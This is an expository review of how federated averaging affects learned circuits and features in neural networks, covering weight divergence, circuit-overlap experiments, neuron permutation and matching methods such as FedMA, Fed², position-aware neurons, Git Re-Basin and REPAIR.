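# Does Federated Averaging Destroy or Preserve Interpretable Structure in Neural Networks?

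## Federated averaging and what it means to preserve a mechanism

Federated learning trains one model on data held by many parties, such as phone users, hospitals or companies, without gathering the data in one place. In its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), each participant, or client, trains its own copy of a neural network, and a central server averages the copies, parameter by parameter, into a single global model. This works well when clients hold similar data but often poorly when they don't. Researchers have measured the resulting loss of accuracy many times, but they know far less about what averaging does to the internal mechanisms each client's copy has learned. A mechanism might disappear, weaken, move elsewhere in the network, or remain intact but unused.

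### One round of averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated averaging at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Photographs and typed messages make good training data but are private, so the algorithm leaves them on the phone. Each training round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine what the network computes).
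2. Each client trains its copy on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for one or more passes through the data.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back. The data stay behind.
4. The server averages the returned parameters, and the result is the global model for the next round.

Clients with more data count for more in the average. If m clients take part, the kth client holds nₖ examples and returns parameters wₖ, and n is the total number of examples those clients hold, then the new global model is

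w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₘ/n)·wₘ

Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 images, and one weight is 0.5 in the first client's model, −0.2 in the second's and 0.1 in the third's. The global model gets 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.25. The server does the same sum for every weight. *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that this multiplies all of a client's parameters by the same number. A client with a tenth of the data therefore contributes a tenth of every weight, including the weights that matter only for a class of image no other client has. If two equally large clients return 0.8 and −0.8, the average is zero, a value that neither client's training produced.

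Privacy is one reason to accept this arrangement, but McMahan and colleagues note that with a very simple text model, the update alone can reveal exactly which words a user typed. The other reason is that phones have slow, unreliable connections but reasonably fast processors, so it makes sense to do a lot of training between exchanges. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FedAvg reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds of communication. Ordinary training took 99,000 updates to do the same, and each update would have needed its own round in the federated setting.

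FedAvg saves communication by letting each client take many training steps before the copies are averaged, which is also the part of the method that is hardest to justify in theory. If every client took one step on all of its data, the average of the copies would equal one step of ordinary training on the pooled data, so averaging would add no new problems. With many steps, the copies drift apart, and nothing guarantees that the average of several working networks will also work. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks for recognising handwritten digits, each network trained on a different 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was far worse than either, but when they started from the same random parameters, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either. FedAvg restarts all its clients from a shared model in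 every round, so its inventors expected the better result to carry over.

### Clients with different data

Those 600-image samples came from the same pool. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) across clients when every client's examples follow the same distribution, as they do when the whole dataset is shuffled and then split among the clients. Data are non-IID when the distributions differ. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes label skew, where clients hold the classes in different proportions, from feature skew, where the inputs themselves differ, and quantity skew, where some clients have more data than others. The dispute over what averaging does to learned mechanisms is mostly about label skew.

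McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case of uneven data. They sorted the MNIST handwritten digits by label, divided them into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients saw only two digits. With identical training settings, a small network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data. They took this as a sign of robustness, since training could have failed outright. Uneven data did not always slow training. When each client held the lines of one speaking role in Shakespeare and the task was to predict the next character, training reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when the data was shuffled across clients. They guessed that a few roles with very long parts made local training especially valuable.

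Later research has focused more on the loss of accuracy. *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (Seo, Catak and Rong, 2025) attributes this loss mainly to inconsistency between the clients' loss landscapes, meaning that parameter values that give a low error on one client's data give a high error on another's. This explanation is about optimisation and leaves open what happens to the detectors for ships or cats inside the network.

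Researchers often vary label skew by drawing the split from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into shares. A single number, α, controls how uneven the shares are. *When to Trust Aggregated Gradients* (2023) explains that each client's mix of classes becomes more lopsided as α shrinks and approaches the IID case as α grows toward infinity.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten clients of equal size would hold 5,000 each. At α = 0.05, one client's 5,000 might consist of 4,100 ships, 800 frogs and 100 horses, with none from the other seven classes. If each of C classes has parameter α, the chance that two images picked at random from the same client belong to the same class is, on average, (1 + α)/(1 + Cα). With ten classes, this is 25% at α = 0.5, 40% at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.05, compared with 10% for IID data. The chance for the example client is also about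 70%, so it is about as lopsided as the average draw at α = 0.05. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 as its setting for strong heterogeneity, so 0.05 is severe by the field's standards.

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable, however. In *When to Trust Aggregated Gradients*, the class parameters sum to α instead of each being equal to it. Under that convention, α = 0.05 with ten balanced classes gives 96%, close to one class per client. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) describes a split that instead divides each class among the clients, so the clients also end up with different amounts of data.

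### Circuits, features and the last layer

The networks studied are mostly convolutional image classifiers. Their early layers slide small filters across the image, and the output of each filter, called a channel, records where a certain pattern occurs. The last layer, called the classification head, converts the output of the layers before it, called the backbone, into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. For a photograph of a ship, the backbone might detect a hull-shaped edge and a stretch of flat blue, which the head would combine into a high score for "ship".

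The hull-shaped edge is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest case, one channel represents one feature. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by XAI* (2022) gives the example of one channel that detects the colour red and another that detects human eyes. It also reports that training the network on a new task can completely change what a channel detects, for example from cats to wheels. The same channel number can therefore refer to different features before and after further training.

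Many channels respond to several unrelated things. In these cases, a feature may instead correspond to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular combination of outputs across many channels. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes these as auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much longer list of components, only a few of which are active for any one input. Each component is a candidate feature that someone still has to interpret.

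In *Mechanistic Analysis of Circuit Preservation in Federated Learning*, Haseeb, Masood and Sohail (2025) define a circuit as the smallest part of a network that can still do one particular job, such as recognising one class. To find it, they freeze the network's weights, attach an on-off switch to every channel and search for the fewest channels that can recognise that class with all the others set to zero. In their small digit classifier, the circuit for "7" might be 20 of the network's 224 channels.

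Intersection over union (IoU) then measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of channels they share divided by the number that belong to either. If the circuit for "7" has 20 channels in one client's copy and 20 in another's, with 10 in common, the IoU is 10/30, or 0.33. Scores range from 0 for circuits with no shared channels to 1 for identical circuits. Interpreting a score requires knowing the circuits' sizes, because two random selections that each take half of a layer's channels already have an IoU of about a third.

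In a linear probe, the researcher tests the backbone by freezing it, discarding the original head and training a new linear classifier on the activations. If the new classifier can tell ships from aeroplanes when the old head could not, the activations still contain information that distinguishes the two classes.

### Four ways to pass or fail

"Preserved" can refer to four separate claims, and an invented case shows that some can be true while others are false. One client holds nearly all the ship photographs, and its copy of the model recognises them with channels 3, 17, 40 and 52 of the last convolutional layer. The server averages this copy with nine others, and the resulting global model gets only 3% of ship photographs right.

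The strictest claim is that the mechanism stays in the same neurons. A search for the ship circuit in the global model finds channels 17, 61, 70 and 88. Only one of these is also in the client's circuit, and the two circuits contain seven distinct channels between them, so the IoU is 0.14. By this standard, averaging has not preserved the mechanism. But low overlap is weak evidence that a function has been lost, because several circuits can perform the same function. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that searches in large language models can find circuits that perform well on the same task but share very little structure.

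A different claim is that the mechanism still works when isolated. Someone sets every channel outside the new circuit to zero, and the remaining network labels 98% of the ship photographs correctly. That accuracy is the circuit's sufficiency. To test necessity, they remove only the circuit and measure how much accuracy is left. If the accuracy falls to zero, the rest of the network had no substitute for the circuit.

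A weaker test is whether the information can still be decoded from the activations. A linear probe trained on the global model's activations recognises 85% of the ships, so the backbone still separates ships from the other classes, whether or not a compact circuit is responsible.

Users of the model care whether the whole network uses the mechanism to reach its answer, and by that measure the invented model fails almost completely. The 98% and the 3% are compatible. Suppose that for a typical ship the four channels of the circuit add 4 points to the score for "ship" and 1 point to the score for "aeroplane". With all other channels set to zero, "ship" wins. In the complete network, the other channels add another half point to "ship" and 5 points to "aeroplane", perhaps because several clients had many aeroplanes and no ships. "Aeroplane" now wins by 6 to 4.5, even though the ship circuit still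 computes the same thing.

Interpretability researchers have long worried that a network may represent a concept without using it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this problem for methods that match channels to human concepts. A good match does not show whether removing the channel would change the network's behaviour with respect to that concept. High accuracy does not show that a client's mechanism for recognising ships survived averaging either. The global model could recognise them by a different mechanism that formed afterwards.

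### The positions and the direct evidence

There are four competing explanations of what averaging does. The first is that it destroys circuits, because clients with different classes push the same weights towards conflicting values. The second is that it combines mismatched neurons. Hidden neurons have no fixed order, so the server may average one client's wheel detector with another's ear detector. *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019) therefore matches neurons across clients before combining them. Research on model merging, which combines separately trained networks, usually only once, suggests a third explanation, that averaging keeps what the clients have in common and dilutes what only one of them learned. The fourth is that the features survive averaging well enough, but the classification head fails to use them.

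Only one study directly measures circuits under FedAvg, and it has supported two of these positions in turn. The December 2025 version by Haseeb and colleagues concluded that circuits collapse. Their 2026 revision, *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, concludes that much of what the clients learned remains but the head can't use it.

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2025) follows the activity of individual neurons to find out which client, say which of several hospitals, is most responsible for a given answer of the global model. It does not test whether the clients' circuits survive averaging. A second direct test may come from a study, still in draft in September 2026, of whether grokking survives FedAvg. Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving the general problem. The study's collection of 36,298 saved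 model files, *Federated grokking*, includes small networks that learn modular addition. Alongside the global models, the files record each client's weights and the Fourier spectra (the mix of frequencies) at successive steps. Following a mechanism through the averaging round by round would require this sort of record.

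## The case that averaging destroys the circuits clients learn

For years, the evidence that clients with different classes undo each other's learning consisted of distances between weights and drops in accuracy. The first version of the study by Haseeb and colleagues also measured the circuits themselves and concluded that they collapse.

### Weight divergence

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), working at the chip designer Arm, measured the problem in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. They used three datasets (MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and one-second recordings of ten spoken words) and divided each among ten clients. The splits ranged from the easiest, where every client got a random sample of all ten classes, to the hardest, where each client got a single class. Test accuracy with the larger of their two batch sizes was as follows:

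| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 98.7% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| FedAvg, IID clients | 98.7% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| FedAvg, two classes per client | 96.3% | 67.0% | 72.3% |
| FedAvg, one class per client | 92.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

They explained the loss by weight divergence. This is the distance between the weights FedAvg produces and the weights ordinary training (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) produces from the same starting point, relative to the size of the latter:

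weight divergence = ‖w(FedAvg) − w(SGD)‖ / ‖w(SGD)‖

Zhao and colleagues calculated the divergence of each layer, which is the distance between its weights under FedAvg and under ordinary training, divided by the length of the ordinary-training weight vector. For example, if a network with two weights ends at (3, 4) under ordinary training and at (3, 3) under FedAvg, the distance is 1, the length of (3, 4) is 5, and the divergence is 0.2. Divergence rose with label skew in every layer, most strongly in the first convolutional layer and the last layer.

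They also proved an upper limit on the divergence, which has two parts. Divergence from the previous averaging step carries over and can grow. Each client then adds more, depending on the learning rate, the number of local steps, the size of the gradients and the gap between the client's mix of classes and the overall mix. That gap is the sum of the absolute differences in each class's share. A client with only one of ten balanced classes differs by 0.9 on its own class and by 0.1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 1.8. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slowly along most of this scale, from 81% at 0 to 78% at 1.08, and then steeply, from 69% at 1.62 to 44% at 1.8.

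One of their tests comes close to showing destruction. They took networks already trained on the task in the ordinary way and continued training them with FedAvg on clients that each held a single class. On CIFAR-10 these networks ended at 62% accuracy, about 20 points below what ordinary training reaches. The networks had working detectors at the start, but we can't determine from accuracy alone whether they lost those detectors or failed to use them.

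Weight divergence is an incomplete explanation for the accuracy loss. The proof limits how far the weights can move, but not how much accuracy the network loses as a result. Reordering a network's hidden neurons can move it far in weight space without changing the function it computes. Divergence also doesn't reliably predict accuracy loss across datasets. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger maximum divergence on CIFAR-10 than on the spoken words, yet accuracy fell slightly more on the spoken words (40 points against 37). And when clients made five passes through their data per round instead of one, they had more time to drift apart, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (44.4% against 43.9%).

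Later research supports parts of this account but has not settled it. Seo and colleagues found that client updates point in less similar directions when data are non-IID. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) repeats the weight-divergence explanation but describes the effect of non-IID data on FedAvg as "not fully settled".

### Following circuits into the global model

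Measuring the distance between weights doesn't identify which weights matter for recognising a 7. Haseeb and colleagues wanted to follow the parts of the network that do matter, which is hard in an ordinary network because the computation for each class is spread over many neurons. They therefore used a method from an OpenAI study, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025).

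Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. The models lost some capability but became much easier to analyze. Circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. For example, the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

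The first version of the Haseeb study applied this approach to MNIST, using a three-layer convolutional network in which 99 to 99.5% of the weights were zero. A mask is the setting of the on-off switches that picks out a digit's circuit. Haseeb and colleagues set the switched-off channels to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed the deleted parts at their average activation so that the rest of the network still received a typical input. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary, and found that performance on the task dropped sharply without it. The first version of the Haseeb study didn't test this, so a mask that works shows only that the circuit is sufficient.

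The baseline had five clients with IID data and ran for ten rounds. The circuits overlapped almost completely, with an IoU near 1.0. This control shows that neither the sparse training nor the search for masks makes the circuits diverge on its own.

With one class per client, the overlap between clients' circuits dropped below 0.3. Some of this drop is expected, because if one client has only 3s and another only 8s, their circuits do different jobs and there is little reason for them to use the same channels. A more telling result came when Haseeb and colleagues applied the mask learned on a client's own copy to the averaged weights. The channels it left on scored close to 100% on that client's class, so the channels that did the job before averaging could still do it afterwards.

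With three classes per client over 50 rounds, overlap was much higher, between 0.6 and 0.9, but accuracy on individual classes repeatedly fell to 0%.

Haseeb and colleagues also tried a split in which the clients had one class in common. The circuit for the shared class stayed stable while the others failed. This is probably the study's best evidence that disagreement between clients does the damage, because all the circuits went through the same rounds of averaging in the same network. But the shared circuit may also have survived because every client trains on its class in every round and so keeps repairing it, while the circuit for a class that only one client holds is repaired only in that client's copy of the network.

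A final experiment varied the proportion of zero weights from 95% to 99.5%, and three of the six circuits failed. Six circuits are too few to show how failure depends on sparsity. The experiment also can't show what happens in an ordinary dense network, because it tested only very sparse networks.

### Shrinking and cancelling

Averaging can weaken a circuit in two different ways, and an invented example shows the difference. Two clients have equal amounts of data. Client A recognises 7s through a path that has one connection in each of two layers, with weights 2 and 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 after the first layer and 6 after the second. Client B recognises 4s through a separate path, and its weights on A's path are zero.

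The server's average halves both of A's weights, to 1 and 1.5, so the same input now produces 1.5 instead of 6. The output falls to a quarter because the weight in each of the two layers is halved, but the path is intact. If a mask switches off everything else, 1.5 is the only score above zero and the network predicts "7".

In the complete network, an output of 1.5 may not be enough to identify a 7. Suppose both clients also have 1s, and both recognise them through a third path with weights 2 and 3. Averaging leaves identical weights unchanged, so this path still produces 6. If a badly written 7 activates both paths fully, the network classifies it as a 1, because 6 is greater than 1.5. So the network can do well on a shared class but fail on an unshared one even though no circuit has disappeared.

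The output shrinks further with more clients and more layers. If only one of five equal clients has the path and it runs through three layers, its output falls by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. A threshold can remove a weak signal entirely. Suppose the second neuron in A's copy subtracts 2 from its input and outputs zero if the result is negative. For an input x, A's path then gives 6x − 2. Averaging halves the threshold to 1 but cuts the signal to a quarter, so the path in the global model gives 1.5x − 1. An input of 1 now produces 0.5 instead of 4, and an input of 0.5 produces 0 instead of 1.

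Cancelling is more serious. If A and B give the same connection weights of +2 and −2, the average is 0. A mask can't restore the connection because masks only switch channels on or off, so the network has to learn the weight again.

Some aggregation methods try to prevent this. *FedProxy* (2026), which fine-tunes language models across clients, adds up the positive and negative changes to each parameter separately. If one side outweighs the other by a set factor, the server averages only the changes on that side. For two equal clients that propose changes of +3 and −2, FedAvg would give 0.5. With a factor of 1.2, FedProxy's rule would give 3. The rule avoids cancellation by discarding one client's contribution to that parameter. For +2 and −2, neither side outweighs the other and the result is zero, as in FedAvg.

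### Where "collapse" fits the evidence

The transplant experiment with one class per client looks like shrinking. Clients used largely separate channels, and each client's channels still worked in the global model once the others were turned off. Calling this a collapse confuses circuits that have little in common with circuits that averaging has stopped from working.

High overlap between circuits does not predict function either. With three classes per client, circuits shared most of their channels, and class accuracy still dropped to zero. "Collapse" could be the right word for this setting, since clients that use the same channels for different purposes can cancel each other's weights. But a high IoU shows only that the clients use the same channels. Their weights on those channels might agree, and the classes might fail because stronger paths outweigh theirs. Comparing the signs of the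 clients' weights inside the shared channels would help distinguish these explanations. The revised version, *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, reports working circuits even for classes on which the global model scores 0%, although a masked model could also pass that test by predicting the same class for every image.

Zhao's results are another reason to doubt a general collapse. The dense networks in that study reached 92% on MNIST with one class per client, a harsher split than three classes per client. A network that never recognised one of the ten digits could not score that high. Something in the sparse networks, or in the way Haseeb and colleagues trained them, may have made the circuits more fragile.

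Pruning is a plausible cause of the loss. Sparse training keeps the largest weights, and averaging shrinks the weights of a circuit that clients don't share. When a client without any 7s next trains and prunes its copy, nothing in its data increases those weights again, so they are among the most likely to be removed. Averaging would then have weakened the circuit before pruning deleted it. A dense network isn't pruned, so it would not lose the circuit this way.

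Both local training and averaging can make the global model worse at a class. Aljahdali, Abdelmoniem and colleagues (2024), in *Flashback*, separated the two effects by comparing class accuracies in the old global model, in each client's copy after training, and in the new global model. On CIFAR-10, they found losses at both stages. Clients got worse at classes missing from their own data, and averaging then lost some of the accuracy the clients still had. They suggest that the second loss might come from averaging weights position by position instead of matching neurons first.

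Aljahdali and colleagues measure losses over a whole round by adding up the drops in accuracy for the classes that got worse, then dividing by the total number of classes. If one of ten classes falls from 80% to 0% while another rises from 0% to 80%, overall accuracy on a balanced test set is unchanged, but the measured loss is 8 points.

Such swings also occur in FedAvg without extreme sparsity. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a run on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a Dirichlet α of 0.1 and ten randomly chosen clients per round. Classes that the global model predicted well after one round often had much lower accuracy after the next. This may be partly because the ten clients in that next round had few examples of those classes. A fall to 0% between rounds is therefore weak evidence about the averaging step. A better test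 would be to search for the circuit in the clients' copies just before the server averages them and in the global model just after.

Another way to test the argument is to remove the conflict and see whether accuracy improves. *CRAFT* (2026) defines a conflict as a negative inner product between a client's update and the combined update, so the two point in partly opposite directions. To a first approximation, the server's step then increases that client's loss. *CRAFT* argues that averaging can raise mean accuracy by favouring clients that agree with the combined update at the expense of the others.

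Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, replaced the average with UPGrad, a rule that adjusts the updates so that the combined step opposes none of them. They kept the step length and client weights the same, so only the direction changed. Their most extreme split of CIFAR-10 gave each of five clients two classes that no other client had. This split produced by far the most conflict, but removing the conflict didn't improve accuracy, which was 38.9% with ordinary averaging and 38.7% with UPGrad over 15 paired runs. On a milder split with 20 clients and α = 0.5, UPGrad gained 0.78 points. Giving every client equal weight, which does not depend on conflict, gained just as much.

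This is a serious problem for the claim that conflicting updates are what ruins FedAvg, but it doesn't rule out damage to circuits. When Gwardys and colleagues varied only α, the benefit of UPGrad grew as the data became more uneven. UPGrad guarantees agreement only with the updates that clients send, and after a full pass of local training these can differ from the direction that would reduce a client's loss. An inner product adds up agreement over all the network's parameters, so two updates can agree overall and still cancel on the few dozen weights that make up a circuit.

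In the first version, Haseeb and colleagues also claimed that averaging turns neurons with one clear role into polysemantic neurons, which serve several unrelated features. This is plausible, because if one client uses channel 12 for the loop of a 6 and another uses it for the crossbar of a 7, the averaged filter may respond a little to both. But they argued for this effect without measuring it. IoU is calculated from which channels belong to a circuit, so it can't show what activates them. Measuring the effect would require comparing the images that activate a given channel in each client's copy with those that activate it in the global model. It would also require a baseline from networks trained without averaging, because Gao and colleagues found that even in their sparse models, some neurons with a clear role in one task responded to other things elsewhere in the training data.

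## The case that the loss comes from mismatched neurons

Averaging can ruin two networks that have learned the same detectors if those detectors are in different channels. Some researchers blame such mismatches for part of the accuracy that FedAvg loses on non-IID data. If they are right, the clients' mechanisms are compatible, and the server could preserve them by putting the neurons in the same order before averaging.

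### One function, many orderings

A hidden neuron's position within its layer has no effect on what the network computes. Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging*, write a network with one hidden layer as

ŷ = σ(xW₁Π)ΠᵀW₂

Here x is the input, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons, W₂ holds the weights out of them, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. The permutation matrix Π reorders the neurons, and its transpose Πᵀ reorders the outgoing weights to match. The two cancel, so the output is the same for any Π, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of L neurons has L! orderings (L × (L − 1) × … × 1). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions of a network with three layers of 512 neurons.

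Suppose two clients each have a network with two hidden neurons. The neurons use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In client A's network, neuron 1 receives the input x₁, neuron 2 receives x₂, and the output weights are (1, −1), so the network computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Client B's network has the same neurons in the opposite order, so neuron 1 receives x₂, neuron 2 receives x₁, and the output weights are (−1, 1). For the input (3, 1), both networks output 2.

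When the server averages A and B, each neuron reads half of x₁ plus half of x₂ and the output weights are (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the server first swaps B's two neurons, along with their connections, B's weights become identical to A's, and the average computes the original function exactly. The output weights cancelled even though A and B compute the same function and needed no further training to reconcile them.

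The same applies to the channels of a convolutional network, as long as the inputs of the next layer change order with them.

### Matching neurons after local training

Wang and colleagues designed federated matched averaging (FedMA) to undo this reordering. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Each client trains its whole network and sends the server the weights of the first layer.
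2. The server matches similar filters across clients, choosing the matches that make the total difference as small as possible, and averages the matched filters. If a filter has no good match, the server adds it to the global model as an extra filter.
3. The clients receive the averaged layer, keep it fixed and retrain all the later layers on their own data.
4. The server repeats this for each layer up to the last. The last layer's outputs are the classes, which already have a fixed order, so it only needs an average, weighted by how much of each class a client holds.

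Matching all the layers of trained networks at once worked for a four-layer digit classifier but failed on VGG-9, a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10.

With 16 clients and a Dirichlet α of 0.5, FedMA reached 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and FedAvg reached 86.3%. On the Shakespeare task, FedMA reached 49.1% and FedAvg 46.6%. Wang and colleagues used the best number of local passes for each method, which on CIFAR-10 was 150 for FedMA and 20 for FedAvg. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons* that FedMA reaches only 84.0% with 20 passes. So the advantage depends on long local training, which makes FedAvg worse and FedMA better.

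Wang and colleagues also looked at what individual filters respond to. Filter 0 of one client and filter 23 of another both picked out the legs of a horse. FedMA matched them, and the resulting global filter still picked out the legs. FedAvg averaged the first client's filter 0 with the second client's filter 0, and the resulting filter no longer clearly picked out the legs.

This example may not carry over to ordinary FedAvg, however. According to an appendix, the clients in the FedAvg runs did not share initial weights, because this was considered more realistic for models already trained separately. The two leg detectors may have been in different positions simply because the networks started out different. Standard FedAvg removes that cause by starting every client from the same model.

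### Keeping neurons in place during training

Other methods are meant to prevent neurons from getting out of order. *Fed²* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts by labelling each neuron with the class it supports most. For each class, it multiplies the neuron's activation on images of that class by the rate at which the class's score changes with that activation. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on ships and each extra unit adds 0.5 to the ship score, it gets 1.0 for ships. If the same neuron has an activation of 3 on frogs but each extra unit adds only 0.1 to the frog score, it gets 0.3 for frogs, so it is labelled "ship".

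They compared one layer across ten clients training VGG-9 on CIFAR-10 and found that neurons in the same position often had different labels. They show this in a picture but don't count how many labels differ. Giving each neuron a single label can also exaggerate differences. A neuron that responds to blue backgrounds may support the ship and aeroplane classes almost equally, so a tiny change could switch its label. And if channel 17 is labelled "ship" in one client's copy and "frog" in another's, that doesn't show that the second client has the same ship detector in a different position.

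Fed² assigns classes to positions in advance. It leaves the structure of the early layers unchanged because their features differ little between classes. It splits the later layers into groups of channels with no connections between groups, and each group feeds only the scores of its own classes. During training, the error on ships, for example, can therefore change only the ship group and the shared early layers. The server then averages each group only with other clients' groups for the same classes. In the comparison with 16 clients, Fed² reached 88.3%, against 87.5% for FedMA.

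Part of this improvement may come from changing the network. Fed² also replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch of images, with group normalisation, which rescales them within groups of channels. In a test with four classes per client, FedAvg on the original network reached 84.1% accuracy. The grouped network reached 85.5% with batch normalisation and 88.3% with group normalisation. Group normalisation slightly lowered the original network's accuracy, so in this test it helped only when combined with grouping.

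Li, Xu and colleagues took a simpler approach, which they call position-aware neurons. They multiply the output of neuron j, in a layer of J neurons, by a fixed number that depends on its position:

1 + A·sin(2πTj/J)

A sets how strongly the factor varies, and T sets how many times it rises and falls across the layer. With their usual settings of A = 0.1 and T = 1, a layer of 100 channels multiplies channel 25 by 1.1 and channel 75 by 0.9. If a wheel detector moved from channel 25 to channel 75, its output would drop by 18%, and the network's answers would change. Because reordering neurons now has this effect, training pushes every client to keep a detector where it is.

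Position-aware neurons raised FedAvg's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.5% in the 16-client comparison and typically added one to two points in other settings. They slightly lowered accuracy in ordinary training on pooled data. When only 40% of the clients took part in each round, FedMA, which matches neurons after training, fell to 48.3%, while FedAvg with position-aware neurons reached 82.9%.

Fixing some weights during training can also help keep neurons matched across copies. *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept a random share of the weights, usually 40%, at their shared initial values in every copy while the rest trained. Because the fixed weights differ from neuron to neuron, two neurons can no longer swap places without changing the network's function. With five networks trained on CIFAR-10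 from the same initial weights, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 21.3% to 48.3%. The individual networks scored about 65%.

FedPFN, a federated learning method, draws a new set of anchors every round so that every weight can be trained. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, it raised a small convolutional network's accuracy from 57.5% to 62.2%. In a separate test with α = 0.3, keeping the same anchors throughout brought almost no gain.

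These gains are hard to credit to neuron order alone, because a client that can change only 60% of its weights also can't drift as far from the others. The mathematical argument for the method has the same ambiguity. It treats the trainable weights as independent random numbers and proves an upper bound on the gap between the mixed network's output and the mix of the two networks' outputs. The bound shrinks as more weights stay fixed. With 40% fixed, it is multiplied by √0.6, a drop of about 23%. That drop would occur even if no neurons would otherwise have changed places, because the two networks have more weights in common.

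### Networks trained separately

Networks that start from different random weights have more mismatched neurons to align. Researchers judge the result of matching by linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low all along the straight line between two networks' weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise along this line above the two networks' average loss. For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the loss peaks at 1.5 between them, the barrier is 1.3. FedAvg with two equally weighted clients produces the network at the midpoint of this line.

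Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture that most networks found by ordinary training have no barrier between them once their neurons are in the right order. They tried three ways of finding that order:

- Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same images.
- Weight matching pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. It needs no data and takes between seconds and a few minutes.
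- Learned matching searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It worked best but required far more computation.

Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNets (a common type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10 by reordering neurons. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this worked for wide ResNets that used layer normalisation instead of the standard batch normalisation. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a barrier remained. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on different datasets, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy. They also constructed networks that no reordering can connect, so success depends on the solutions that training tends to find.

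Jordan and colleagues explain why good matching often isn't enough. Even after matching, the activations of paired neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. If two signals have equal variance and a correlation of c, their average has 0.5 + 0.5c times that variance. At c = 0.4 this factor is 0.7, so the first layer loses 30% of its variance. The loss tends to grow with depth. In a 35-layer network, the last layers gave nearly the same output for every image, which made it impossible to tell the images apart.

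Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each channel of the averaged network until its mean and spread match the average of the two originals. On ImageNet, it cut the barrier between two matched ResNet50 networks from 76% to 20%. Rescaling channels can't create new detectors, so much of the information must still have been in the averaged network. The same calculation gives a larger loss of variance when more networks are averaged. If ten networks all had pairwise correlations of 0.4, their average would keep 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%, of the variance in the first layer.

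Matching many networks is also harder than matching two. *Git Re-Basin* includes a procedure that reorders the neurons of one network at a time to fit the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that an average of unmatched networks usually performs poorly, which makes it a poor target. It proposes merging the networks in pairs instead, turning eight into four, then two, then one.

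### Whether federated clients reorder their neurons

Clients in FedAvg start every round from the same global model. For a wheel detector to change channels, local training would have to weaken it in one channel and build it up in another within a single round. This seems most likely early in training, before channels have specialized, or when clients train for a long time between averaging steps. Every client starts the next round with the same channel order, so differences in order can't build up across rounds.

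McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of digit classifiers and got good results only when both networks started from the same weights, which suggests that a shared start does much to keep neurons matched. Each network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and made 20 passes through its own images, which was about when it began to overfit. So even fairly long local training did not reorder the neurons enough to spoil the average. But the networks were small and the data IID, so the experiment does not show what happens when clients hold different classes.

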